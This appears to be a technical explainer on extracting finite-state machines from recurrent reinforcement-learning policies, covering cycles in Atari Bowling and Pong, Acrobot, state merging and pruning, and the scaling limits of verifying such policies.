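The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so its next state never depends on the screen. It performs an opening sequence of actions, then repeats a fixed loop of actions.

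A machine with 49 states that receives a constant observation must return to an earlier state within 49 steps and then repeat itself, so a loop was inevitable in a long enough game. The loop can have a single state, which corresponds to a fixed point, as in Freeway, where the agent always moves up. The Bowling loop is more interesting because its actions vary.

The cycle is also internal to the quantised network. Quantisation gave every frame the same feature code, so the GRU received constant input throughout the game, as it would in an input-freezing test, and it still kept cycling.

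The original GRU may not have the same cycle. With 128 entries in the hidden-state code, the Bowling machine had 26 states before merging and 24 after. If both quantised networks had chosen the same actions as the original, merging should have reduced their machines to the same size, so at least one seems to have played differently from the original, although both scored 60. A direct test would hold the original network's image features constant and check whether its hidden state keeps cycling.

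### From machine loops to periodic orbits

In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues studied how loops in a finite state machine relate to the dynamics of a network that exactly reproduces the machine's behaviour. Each machine state q corresponds to a region of hidden states that lead to the same outputs as q for every possible future input. If repeating one input takes the machine through m states and back to the first, then the network's update under this input maps each region into the next, and m updates map the first region into itself.

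If those m updates contract a closed region, they have exactly one fixed point there, and the network has a stable m-step cycle. Without contraction, the region may not contain an attractor. In experiments, Tiňo and colleagues found that machine cycles of two and five states corresponded to attracting periodic orbits with the same number of steps. They also cite Casey's proof that a network must have an attractor for a one-state loop if it is to work despite small amounts of noise.

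This theory assumes that the network reproduces the machine for inputs of any length. A game policy, however, only has to work until the game ends, so its hidden state could spiral slowly towards a fixed point and still look like a loop because it passes through the same codes repeatedly.

Quantising can also create a stable cycle. The rule h(t+1) = 1 − h(t), which solves the parity task, has no limit cycle because its orbit depends on the starting state. If we replace every value below 0.5 with 0.25 and every other value with 0.75 before each update, the state alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 from any start, and the next quantisation removes small disturbances.

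Merging states can also make a loop shorter than the period of the hidden state. For example, if a hidden state repeats every six steps but its actions repeat every three, merging can reduce the six-state loop to three states.

### Pong with and without memory

In the merged machine for Pong, the observation symbol alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy does not need memory. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging puts very different game situations into the same state, so they analysed the machines before merging.

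Danesh and colleagues first simplified the diagrams by collapsing sequences of states with no branches. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The Pong machine had one decision point, which it reached once per round, and three loops started there. The choice of loop depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal that did not lower the score. A single loop was enough for a perfect score of 21, and the resulting machine did not use its observations.

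The two accounts of Pong are less contradictory than they seem. Suppose a game repeats four frames and the policy responds with left, left, right and right. The policy's machine has four states and four observation symbols, but each state occurs with only one symbol, so 12 of the 16 entries in the transition table are empty. The merging algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite is designed for incomplete tables. It can combine the two "left" states and the two "right" states, which leaves a machine that chooses its action from the current frame alone. A machine that ignores the frames and cycles through four states would produce the same actions.

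The Pong machine had 380 states and 374 observation symbols before merging, so it may have had similar gaps. One could test whether the original network uses memory by giving it a frame from one moment of the game and a hidden state from another.

After pruning, the machines for all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied played a fixed sequence of actions. This does not mean that the networks had internal cycles, because the games are deterministic and, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, some fixed sequence of actions always works. The pruned Pong machine also had 268 observation symbols for 271 states, so the features that reached the GRU were changing almost constantly. The GRU might have needed those changes to keep moving between states, even though a table of its states does not. Even for Bowling, their unmerged machines had more than 500 observation symbols, so the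 single symbol in the earlier study is not a general property of agents that play the game.

Acrobot is a clearer example of a closed-loop cycle. The agent swings up a two-link arm by applying torque at the joint between the links. In the pruned machine, one state applies torque in one direction until the joint's velocity changes, then another applies it in the opposite direction. Alternating between the two builds up the swing. If the observation stopped changing, the machine would stay in one state, so the cycle depends on the arm's movement.

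The method works less well when the environment is more random. In a simulated moon landing, pruning still left 184 or 230 decision points, depending on the size of the codes. When Danesh and colleagues made the Atari games stochastic, different episodes shared few states. They suggest that the quantisation may be inadequate, or that the policies may really store many separate action sequences.

### How finite-state extraction scales

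A finite-state machine would help verify whether a policy can ever take an undesirable action. But extraction methods for this purpose rely on discretisation that scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, according to Marzari and Marchesini's *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites Carr et al. (2021). With three levels per unit, even a 32-unit network has 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possible states.

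Koul and colleagues avoid this growth by listing only the states that occur. The resulting machine is small enough to study, but studying it cannot rule out bad actions in states that never occurred. The missed fire button in Breakout shows how much a single rare situation can matter.

Marzari and Marchesini prove that it is also #P-hard to calculate exactly what proportion of the reachable hidden states would lead to an undesirable action, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. They estimate the proportion instead. For a given observation, they use a classifier to identify hidden states that the policy could plausibly reach, then sample from them and count how many lead to the undesirable action.

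The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of units. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate a proportion to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. Errors in the classifier add to this uncertainty. The method estimates the probability of undesirable actions but does not identify the cycles or fixed points that produce them.
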